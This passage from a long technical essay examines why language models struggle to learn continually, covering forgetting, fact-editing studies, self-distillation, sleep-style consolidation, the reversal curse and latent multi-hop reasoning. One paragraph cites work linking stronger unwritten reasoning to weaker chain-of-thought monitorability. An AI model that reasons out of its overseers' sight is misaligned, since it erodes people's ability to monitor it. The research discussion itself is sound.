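The context has exactly the same effect on this step as adding $\Delta W$ to the weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every layer of a transformer.

This equation is weaker support than it looks. The change $\Delta W$ depends on $a$, so it differs for every token and does not persist. It is also very restricted. In Llama 3 70B, $W$ has about 235 million entries, but 36,864 numbers are enough to specify $\Delta W$. Training can change all the entries independently, and its changes persist.

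Another participant pointed out that the cache doesn't get around the limit on depth. The entries that layer 5 can read contain only what the first four layers computed, so a conclusion from layer 80 can reach layer 5 of the next pass only as a written token. The critic accepted this but suggested that models might manage despite the limit. The cache therefore saves the model from rereading its explanation but doesn't give it a deeper understanding than the text provides. The remaining disagreement is about whether a model can write text that its own early layers can interpret.

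Sheffield and colleagues describe designs that would avoid this bottleneck. In what they call a full-bandwidth transformer, the internal numbers from one pass can feed directly into the next. If frozen models of this kind learned new fields from context and ordinary ones didn't, the cause would be architecture in the narrow sense. Byrnes doubts that such a model would learn a practical learning algorithm either.

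His position also depends on how many layers a model needs for each new concept, which nobody has measured. If each concept takes three layers, an 80-layer model could build more than 20 concepts on top of one another in a single pass, which might cover an introductory course, but if each takes 20, it could build only four.

Other critics cited experiments in which frozen models, trained to imitate another program's progress, seemed to have learned how to learn. In one, the model improved faster than the program it had copied. Byrnes suspected that the model had seen the program's later, better play during training and so had learned the task itself. The critic who had cited the result conceded that it couldn't rule this out.

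### Models that have never seen a computer

Nobody in the debate knew of anyone who had run the linear algebra experiment. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the closest one so far in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, then gave it a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write others. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same architecture on text from the web, which includes program code.

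With 100 attempts at each problem, the old-text models solved far fewer than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. All the old-text models' correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understood the idea of an inverse.

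Byrnes would have predicted the poor result, but so would someone who thinks compute is the limit. Training this model took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly 1/150 as many as Kimi K2 required. Errors in scanned text also make old books much less useful for training. The model received example programs but no textbook to explain them, and it had no training in long written reasoning. The slow improvement with scale is mild evidence against a hard limit, though copying and adjusting examples requires few new concepts that build on one another.

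Other experiments test whether models can invent ideas instead of learning them from a book. According to 科技日报, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it the observations that led to quantum theory and relativity. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026) that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if given them, but could not have come up with them. A model that failed Hla's test might therefore still pass Byrnes's.

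Later knowledge also leaks into these models. Levine and colleagues' model can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, probably because of wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Leaks matter less for the Python test, since a modern introduction to a novel is unlikely to teach a model programming, but they could easily spoil a test about relativity. Retraining a modern model on old books would be worse, because such a model has no real cutoff (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

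Learning an unfamiliar language from a grammar book, as the agent that translated Kalamang had to do, is less demanding. The words are new to the model, but it learned what verbs and suffixes are in training. Much of the buyer's job is similar, because the firm's suppliers and spending limits are new to the model but orders, contracts and deadlines are not. Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, his argument would explain only the part of the buyer's advantage that comes from concepts the model didn't learn in training.

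A large laboratory could test this directly by removing linear algebra from modern training data, training models with different numbers of layers, and giving each the same textbooks. Some models would have to answer immediately, some could reason in writing with no length limit, and others would update their weights by training on the books. Byrnes predicts that written reasoning would fail however long it continued. If scores kept rising with longer reasoning, that would be evidence against his prediction and for compute as the limit. If only the retrained models succeeded, frozen weights would be the limit.

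## Writing new knowledge into a model's weights

Byrnes's argument applies only while the weights stay frozen. One participant in the discussion of his essay, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, described two ways to change them. A developer can retrain the model from scratch, which keeps getting more expensive, or train it further in steps, which risks catastrophic forgetting. Most research on continual learning looks for a method between the two.

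### How storing one fact damages another

Take a single block of weights $W$ inside the network. A question about valve supplier A reaches the block as a list of numbers $k$, which we can scale to length 1, and the block's output is $Wk$. Suppose the correct output is $v$. One step of gradient descent changes the block to

$$W' = W + \eta\,(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

With $\eta = 1$, $W'k$ equals $v$ exactly, so one step stores the fact. But the same change affects every other question that passes through the block. If a question about supplier B arrives as the list $k_B$, its output moves by

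$$(W' - W)\,k_B = (k \cdot k_B)\,(v - Wk)$$

The answer about B stays the same when the two lists don't overlap, because $k \cdot k_B$ is then zero, but an overlap of 0.8 moves it by 80% of the correction meant for A. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) explains forgetting in a similar way, saying that the old examples don't constrain the update because they are absent from the new training. A real network has many such blocks with other operations between them, which makes the damage harder to predict.

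In this small example, alternating training between the two facts fixes the problem. Correcting B disturbs A again, but only by 64% of the original correction, and correcting A then disturbs B by less than before. After ten rounds, about 1% of the error remains. The block could store both facts from the start, but training on A alone does not move its weights towards values that fit both.

### The price of retraining on everything

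Retraining on old and new data together does the same thing on a large scale. For the earlier 70-billion-weight model, this means repeating the whole training run of about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which costs about $17 million at the chip price and speed used earlier. Including the factory buyer's six-month record of 12.5 million tokens would add less than a millionth to that cost. Training on her record alone would take $5.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations and cost about $14, so nearly all the money goes toward preserving what the model already knew.

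A company with a million customers could retrain one model for all of them at $17 per customer, but that would put each firm's private facts into a model its competitors also use. Retraining a separate model for each of a thousand firms would cost $17 billion per update. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) call full retraining effective but impractical for frequent updates.

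So forgetting is partly a problem because retraining is expensive. If computation were nearly free, a provider could retrain a private model for each firm every night. Even then, the model probably couldn't use the €8,000 limit if it appeared only once among 15 trillion tokens, because models store facts well only after training on them many times.

Rehearsal is a cheaper version of the same idea. The developer mixes a sample of old examples into the new material. With a hundred old tokens for every new one, the buyer's record would cost about $1,400. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) describes rehearsal as the dominant remedy for forgetting. A firm that adapts somebody else's model usually doesn't have the original training text, so some researchers ask a model to write the rehearsal examples itself. This adds expense, and the model may repeat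 memorised text.

Other methods protect the old weights directly. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists several, including elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ measures how much earlier tasks depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Over a long series of updates, the penalties accumulate until the network is too constrained to learn. Giving each task its own weights avoids this, but it requires knowing where one task ends and the next begins, and the model keeps growing.

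Ordinary further training on newer text can bring a model somewhat up to date. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The questions came from web pages published after the newest training text, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Five of the six improved, and the average gain was small, at 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result concerns a general sense of current events, so it doesn't show whether a model would remember an individual fact, such as a firm's spending limit.

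### Reciting a fact and using it

O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, tracked individual facts from training through up to a hundred later updates. He used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and 247 invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". Most contradict what a model would normally assume, so it can't guess the answers. In most experiments he trained LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights described earlier.

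Some questions required the model to repeat the fact, while others required it to use the fact, for example to work out whether a solid Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. O'Neill graded every answer twice. Strict grading accepted only the requested conclusion ("no"), and lenient grading also accepted a statement of the fact that implies it. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model recites a fact without using it.

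After training on only the bare sentence stating a fact, the model correctly answered 97% of recall questions but only 40% of questions that combined the fact with general knowledge. Training on broader material, which included paraphrases, questions, worked implications and contrasts, raised accuracy on the combined questions to 60%. Putting the fact in the prompt, without training on it, gave 83%.

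O'Neill ran a controlled test on 32 of the facts to see which part of the study material helped, and found that varied wording mattered more than worked reasoning. Training on the bare sentence left a gap of 27.4 points between lenient and strict scores. Training on 24 varied prompts that asked only for the fact cut the gap to 5.4 points, although none of them showed the model a conclusion. Training on examples that used the fact produced scores 8.7 points lower than training on the varied prompts.

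Whether a model retains knowledge can also depend on whether the source material is in view during training. *SE-Bench* (2026) fine-tuned models to use software documentation. Models trained with the documentation in view failed completely when it was absent from the test, while those trained without it in view kept the knowledge.

### What survives later updates

O'Neill then wrote twenty facts into the model one after another and retested the earlier ones. When the model had trained on bare sentences, its accuracy on those facts fell from 65% just after learning to 1%. When it had trained on the broader study material, its accuracy was still 46%. In a longer run with other facts, accuracy after training on study material levelled off at 25–28% by the hundredth update.

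A further experiment suggests that broad study does not make a memory more durable. O'Neill stored 24 facts by each method, then ten more by each method, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly under both methods before the later updates.

| | Later facts as bare sentences | Later facts as study material |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier facts as bare sentences | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Earlier facts as study material | 7.8% | 44.2% |

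The rows barely differ, but the columns differ by 37.6 points on average, so whether a fact survived depended on how the model learned the facts that came after it. At the factory, a model trained on carefully prepared material about the €8,000 limit in March could still forget the limit after a hasty update in April. The hasty updates also made the model worse at using facts in its prompt, so they may damage the model generally rather than erase particular facts.

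The forgotten facts had not disappeared from the weights. O'Neill measured how much more probable each sentence became when the model learned it, and how much of that increase remained after twenty updates. For facts on which the model now got every question wrong, 57% of the increase remained under bare-sentence training, after he corrected for general drift. Under study training 67% remained, but the model had completely forgotten only three facts. In 70% of its wrong answers after bare-sentence training, the model gave the content of the latest fact it had learned. This resembles the overlap between suppliers A and B, in which a question leads to the wrong stored answer.

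When O'Neill put the original sentences back into the study-trained model's prompt, it again answered 77–80% of the questions. He concludes that weights are the wrong place for facts that a system must retrieve on demand and preserve through further training. This is close to the broad architecture test. Changing the weights worked less well than leaving them frozen and supplying a note.

One limit of this result is that each fact was one sentence long, which made the task easy for notes. O'Neill also repeated only the test of reciting and using facts on a model with 8 billion weights, not the test of forgetting. The study doesn't show whether a model a hundred times larger would forget less, as the compute explanation predicts.

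Training the model on many facts together worked better than training it on them in sequence. When O'Neill trained it on 100 or 200 facts at once, it answered 62–72% of the questions, compared with 12–53% for earlier facts after twenty separate updates. This supports joint training as a remedy, but it did not help in the long run of updates, where he trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the facts so far every twenty updates. Accuracy after a hundred updates was 25%, no better than without the retraining, and he has no explanation for this.

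### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation changes only the training. The same model plays two parts. The teacher has the new fact $s$ in its prompt, and the student has only the question $x$. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ so that it predicts each next token as the teacher would:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

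For example, the teacher, given a note about the €8,000 limit, answers that a €6,000 order can go out today. The student learns to give the same answer without the note. It copies all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for unrelated words, which keeps the rest of its behaviour close to the original.

The results depended heavily on the choice of teacher. O'Neill wrote twenty facts in sequence with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. General ability rose by 2 points and the model retained 54% accuracy on the earlier facts, his best result for separate updates. When the latest version of the model was the teacher instead, each round of training copied the previous round's errors. General ability fell by 31 points and the model retained 21% accuracy on the earlier facts.

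In sequential training, a frozen reference protects general abilities much better than it protects new facts. Two other attempts to protect facts were no more successful. O'Neill changed the direction of each update to avoid a measured conflict with earlier facts, but this improved accuracy by 1.4 points, no more than a random change of direction did. A penalty on drift raised accuracy after bare-sentence training from 1% to 36%, but the model learned fewer new facts.

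### Eight methods on one budget

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B. Every method had the same compute budget for each stage of a test, though for reinforcement learning the researchers counted the budget in update steps. Two methods rewrote the prompt and left the weights unchanged, four trained the weights, and two compressed text into small or temporary changes to the network.

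In the first test, the model studied tool use, finance and biology in turn. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best version, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain while the model studied biology. Only SDFT, a form of self-distillation, finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects. Scores for the compression methods stayed roughly flat or fell.

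The second test used facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and the order reversed. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA did best on the changed facts, at up to 0.24, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, gained 1.6 points on the changed facts on average and was the only weight-training method that did not improve on one kind of fact while getting worse on the other.

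The teacher in this version of SDFT was the model from the end of the previous stage. It pulled the student back towards its old predictions, which helps when the old material is still true but hurts when a fact needs correcting. This teacher also changed from stage to stage, which O'Neill's experiment suggests is a second reason for the damage.

Reinforcement learning did well here but achieved almost nothing for O'Neill, probably because the two tests taught different kinds of facts. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. A model may occasionally guess the new holder of a real office, but O'Neill's model never came up with a metal that melts in the cold. Reinforcement learning also did badly on a third test, predicting share prices from annual reports, where a reward often reflects luck.

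No method did well everywhere, and systems that keep their knowledge outside the weights have similar trouble. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* presents ImprintBench, which tests systems on news, changes to open-source software and the histories of individual users. Its questions cover six abilities:

- learning a new fact;
- replacing an outdated one;
- working out what an indirect reference means;
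- combining several facts;
- using a fact that matters although nobody mentioned it;
- recognising what the system doesn't know.

In the study, both retrieval-based and training-based methods failed systematically. The abilities tested are similar to the correcting and connecting in the buyer's example. Because the training-based methods failed too, letting the weights change is not enough on its own to provide these abilities.

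### Giving each update its own place

Jessy Lin, Luke Zettlemoyer and colleagues proposed sparse memory fine-tuning in 2025 to remove the overlap between facts. They replace one of the network's MLPs with a table of about a million small memory slots, and each token uses only a few dozen of them. Training on new text changes only the slots which that text uses much more than ordinary text does. This pushes $k \cdot k_B$ in the formula at the start towards zero.

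On a stream of new trivia facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score on older questions by 89%, LoRA by 71%, and sparse updates to a memory table by 11%. The researchers matched the methods on how much they had learned, not on how much compute they used, and the model had only about 1.3 billion weights. The memory table is part of the architecture, so a developer has to build it in before the main training. The result is good evidence that forgetting depends partly on where a network stores new facts.

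Doc-to-LoRA, which researchers at Sakana AI described in early 2026, lets a model learn a new document without further training. A second network reads the document and, in one forward pass, produces a LoRA adapter for the main model, which can then answer questions about the document without having it in context. In a test that hides one fact in a long text, a main model with about 2 billion weights was nearly perfect on texts more than four times as long as its context window. The main model's architecture stays the same, but the second network needs a long training run of its own, which is worthwhile only for a firm with many documents. The firm would also need to combine hundreds of these adapters, and O'Neill's results suggest that this would cause problems.

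Test-time training updates some of a model's weights using its current input. In one version, the model is trained on the worked examples in a puzzle before it attempts the answer. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used this in 2024 to bring a model with 8 billion weights to 53% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. This required extra training for every puzzle, so it was not a comparison at equal compute. Other versions, such as Google's Titans, also change the architecture.

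The version in the eight-method comparison, called in-place test-time training, resets its changes after each input. It therefore can't accumulate knowledge, and its scores on the Wikipedia facts stayed near the baseline. Without the reset, the method would become a long series of small updates, with the usual risk of forgetting.

### Nested Learning and sleep

In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) of Google treat a model as a set of nested learning problems and propose changing how often its different parts learn. They hope this will reduce or even avoid catastrophic forgetting. In their framework, an ordinary transformer has only two speeds, with attention adapting at every token and the MLPs never changing after training.

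The Hope architecture puts several MLP blocks between these extremes. Block $\ell$ collects corrections and applies them once every $C^{(\ell)}$ tokens. One block might update every 1,000 tokens, the next every 5,000 and the next every 10,000. Slower blocks keep old material for longer, though their updates can still overwrite some of it.

The sleep framework adds a way to move knowledge from a fast block to a slower one. Google Research's *The sleep framework* announced it to a wider public in October 2026. According to Behrouz and colleagues, the first stage has four steps:

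1. The software calculates the next update to the fast block but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as the teacher. The student has the updated fast block and the new weights, and training changes only the new weights until the student behaves like the teacher.
4. The software applies the update and clears the extra weights that the fast block had gained in earlier sleeps.

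In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own study material about what it has recently learned. The software trains temporary copies of the model on selected pieces of this material and rewards the model for pieces that improve a copy's answers. Dreaming builds on SEAL, an earlier method that also trains a model to write its own study material.

The researchers tested the full design by training models on short passages and then asking questions without showing them the passages.

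| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with an ordinary transformer | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep with four memory speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| The same without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

This table separates the effects of architecture and training fairly well. Going from an ordinary transformer to four memory speeds added 0.8 points with one passage and 1.9 with 200. Dreaming added 13.2 and 10.0 points respectively. Most of the gain therefore came from better study material, which fits O'Neill's finding about varied restatements. However, the model learned the 200 passages in a single training run, so the result doesn't show whether it would retain them after later updates.

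Another experiment did test learning in sequence, by having models learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in the context. Ordinary in-context learning worked for each language alone but lost most of its benefit when the model was given both. Hope did better with more sleep stages, and with three it nearly matched its results for one language at a time. This is better evidence for the architecture, but two languages are a very short sequence.

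Behrouz and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning was four times as efficient as sleep for the same number of steps. But fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as sleep to reach the same scores in mathematics. They made no such comparison for remembering facts.

The methods differ so much in what they change and how researchers tested them that their best scores can't be ranked against each other.

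| Method | What it changes | Weights in the models tested | Equal compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Training | 4 and 8 billion | Equal budget per stage at 8 billion, equal steps in some tests at 4 billion |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Layout and training | About 1.3 billion | No, matched on facts learned |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Adds a second network that writes updates | About 2 billion | No |
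| In-place test-time training | Which weights may change during use | 8 billion | Equal budget per stage |
| Nested Learning (Hope) | Layout and timing of updates | 0.76 to 8 billion | Not in the tests of learning in sequence |
| Sleep | Layout and training | 1 to 8 billion | No, but compared on time to equal mathematics scores |

All of these models are far smaller than Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. The missing experiment is a compute test that uses the same method to write the same series of facts into models of increasing size.

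### Judgement that is hard to write down

Most of these experiments concern facts, which a firm can also keep in a file. Weight updates may be more useful for skills that people struggle to describe, such as the biologist's ability to recognise a macrophage, but O'Neill did not test skills.

*SIA* (2026) describes a system that improved both its harness and its weights on three tasks. In one, a model had to choose among 191 criminal charges. Training the weights made it better at separating similar charges, such as different kinds of theft or assault, without any hint in the prompt. This is quite close to the biologist's problem. In another task, cleaning up biological measurements, the model learned from training to round its estimates to whole numbers no smaller than zero. The harness had never produced this rule, but a person could have added it in one line.

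The system could check its answers on each task, but the buyer gets much less feedback of this kind. If someone marked 20 of her decisions right or wrong on each of her 125 days, the marks would carry at most 2,500 bits. At Landauer's rate, she retains about 7.2 million bits over the same period, nearly all of it from what she reads, sees and hears. A model that learned only from marked answers would miss most of what she retains.

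## Connecting facts that were learned separately

A model can store two facts in its weights and still fail to connect them. The factory buyer ordered valves early because she connected the supplier's late deliveries with the June shutdown. A model that had learned both facts might recall either one when asked and still order too late. Language models have failed at much simpler connections, such as inferring "B is A" from "A is B".

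### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on sentences about invented people. Thirty facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and thirty put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also included other facts in both orders, so the model could learn that such sentences are reversible.

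| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked reversed questions about people whose names had come first in the training sentences, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. Smaller versions of GPT-3, down to 350 million weights, failed in the same way, so a 500-fold increase in size made no difference. Training on many more sentences didn't help either.

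Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals.

The formula for a single training step, from the discussion of supplier A and supplier B, suggests why this happens. Training on the name-first sentence changes the weights so that the numbers for "Daphne Barrington" produce the film. A question about the film reaches the weights as a different list of numbers. The update changes the answer to that question only if the two lists overlap, and then it moves the answer towards the film. Nothing in the update leads from the film back to the director. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive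 Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. After training on facts in one direction, the model gives the right name exactly the same score as every other candidate name when tested in the other direction.

Models had no such trouble when the sentence was in the prompt. Attention can match the film's title in the question with the same title in the sentence, and by then the model has already processed the director's name. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) cites 2025 work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues for the general pattern that models use information in context flexibly but often can't do the same with knowledge in their weights. O'Neill's model also used invented facts better when they were in the prompt than after it was trained on them.

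### Changing what the model practises

If models struggle to reverse facts because they train on text in only one direction, developers can also train them on reversed text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both as written and with its word order reversed, keeping the words within each name in their original order. This produced far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same compute. They argue that even training on the whole internet would not remove the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in both orders.

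The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama, which was trained only to predict the next token, scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared training objectives more closely. They trained models on most facts in both directions and on the rest in only one, then tested the missing reversals. In masked training, the model has to restore a hidden part of a sentence, so it sometimes has to produce the director from the film.

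| Test facts | Gemma 3 (4 billion weights), ordinary training | Gemma 3, masked training | BERT (340 million weights), masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |

BERT, the smaller network, did much better than Gemma. BERT's attention also covers the words both before and after each position, so its architecture may explain part of its lead, but a lack of size clearly doesn't explain Gemma's worse performance.

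Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at what the successful models had learned. When the training never hid the first name in a sentence, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in Gemma the step from one to the other looked no different from the step to an unrelated fact. The models seemed to have stored two separate entries rather than one fact they could use in either direction. If so, training a model to use a fact in one way may do little to help it use that fact in other ways.

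Ma and colleagues got more encouraging results by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new information, to the training data of a model with a billion weights. The model's accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 50%, with no reversed facts in the data and no change to the architecture. In their proof, the extra sentences force the network to link each name to itself, and the simplest weights that do this also link husbands back to wives. The proof assumes that the model already treats "husband" and "wife" as opposites, which a pretrained model may well do.

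The reversal curse comes more from how models are trained than from a shortage of compute. A model can reverse a fact that is in its context, so a developer can have it write out reversals and other consequences of facts, then train it on them. O'Neill's study material worked somewhat like this. This method helps with the consequences that someone thought to ask for.

### Two facts in a single pass

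Most connections involve two different facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model has to recall the year and then the host. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Many researchers make the model answer immediately, so it has to do both steps without writing out its reasoning.

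A right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. Johansson's name often appears near "United States", so the model may have just learned that association. Yang and colleagues removed questions where the first person or thing named and the answer might have appeared together in the training text.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asking questions that required combining two facts. Without writing out the steps, the models failed when both facts were invented, though they could succeed when one came from ordinary training. When they could write out the steps, they did well on the questions that combined two invented facts.

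Limited serial depth probably explains part of why models struggle to connect facts they learned separately. The model has to find the intermediate answer in its lower layers and look up the next fact in a higher one. If the second fact is available only in the lower layers, the model finds the intermediate answer too late to use it. A widely repeated fact may be more likely to be stored at several depths than one learned from a few sentences. Some experiments suggest that a model needs about twice as many weights to answer two-hop questions as to recall the individual facts, as if it had to learn each fact twice.

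In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested whether newer models could connect facts they already knew. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
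| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and he thinks there is a small chance that Gemini was still reasoning without showing it.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question. These numbers carry no information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. Adding them raised Gemini's three-hop score from 18% to 34%. This is unusually direct evidence that compute was limiting the score, since the weights and the question stayed the same.

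Greenblatt also put lookup tables with the relevant facts in the prompt. With the tables and question repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of those with four hops. Without tables, it had done worse on the main test than Opus 4. The tables reduce the task to matching words, which isn't quite the same skill, but the result suggests that the hard part is retrieving facts from the weights in sequence.

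GPT-6 Astra can manage longer chains. One new question asks the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. When told to answer immediately, Astra was right in all 20 attempts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 30%. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When the question also replaced the Danube's name with "the longest river through Einstein's birthplace", Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

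### Whether scale helps

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this ability in 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They had the models answer 43 sets of questions without written reasoning, then estimated how long a person needs for a question that each model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, the estimate was about three minutes. This time doubled roughly every year, though the doubling time could be anywhere from five and a half months to almost two years. Most of the progress on longer tasks since GPT-4 came from written reasoning.

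Their trend reaches about 25 minutes in 2030. Early tests on competition mathematics have already put Astra at around 30 minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without written steps, as did models with certain changes to their architecture. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence linking lower perplexity to better unwritten reasoning.

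Developers can lower perplexity with more compute, but also with better data or a better design, so the relationship supports the compute explanation without ruling out the other two. The cause is especially unclear for Astra. According to draganover, it is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers more than once. A loop would let the model find an intermediate answer in a late layer and then return to an early layer to look up the next fact. Astra's serial depth is at most about twice GPT-4's, but even that might help a great deal if it gives the model a second chance to look things up. Its improvement could therefore come from pretraining, the loop, or both.

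Scale seems to help models connect familiar facts, but larger GPT-3 models were no better at reversing new ones. The buyer's case is closer to the second, because her supplier's habits and her plant's shutdown dates would be new facts in the weights, like the pairs of invented facts that GPT-4o could not connect. Repeating the GPT-4o experiment with Astra would show whether better pretraining or looping has fixed the problem for new facts too.

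Models can already overcome much of their difficulty connecting separately learned facts by reasoning in writing before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that, in tests of 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts but couldn't always recall them. Thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't produce directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. For instance, a model asked to name an obscure woman's son could go through famous actors and recall each one's mother. This uses more tokens but doesn't require changing the model's weights.

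### Connections nobody asked for

Nobody asked the buyer whether the supplier's delays would affect the shutdown. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming*, argues that models lack any equivalent of the thoughts that come to people when their minds wander. He proposes a background process that would run while a model is otherwise idle:

1. Software picks two random items from everything the system has stored.
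2. A model looks for a link between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a hypothesis.
3. A second prompt asks a model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software saves the best ideas, and later rounds can combine them with other items.

The proposal relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. Branwen also thinks that searching pairs of facts may be enough. If three facts matter together, the process only has to find one interesting pair, save it, and later combine it with the third fact. This fails when none of the pairs looks interesting by itself, a case he considers too rare to be worth searching for.

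Branwen started by observing that language models had never produced a real breakthrough. This is no longer true, because an AI has refuted Erdős's conjecture. But Erdős had already posed that problem, so the result is little evidence of whether a model would notice something nobody had thought to look for.

### The price of looking everywhere

A million concepts form about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples needs $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token, so spending 1,000 tokens on each pair takes

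$$5 \times 10^{11} \times 1{,}000 \times 1.4 \times 10^{11} = 7 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

or about 11 times the model's training compute. The table uses the earlier chip price and speed, and compares this search with one through the buyer's own notes, assuming ten notes a day for 125 days. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, so real costs would be higher.

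| Material | Combinations | Number | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 notes | Pairs | 780,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ | $300 |
| | Triples | 325 million | $4.5 \times 10^{22}$ | $120,000 |
| A million concepts | Pairs | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | $7 \times 10^{25}$ | $190 million |
| | Triples | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{31}$ | $63 trillion |

A large AI company could afford to examine every pair of a million concepts, but examining every triple would cost about 330,000 times as much, which is beyond any plausible budget. For a single job, though, compute is hardly an obstacle. Examining every pair of facts in the buyer's notes, including the supplier's delays and the shutdown dates, would cost a few hundred dollars.

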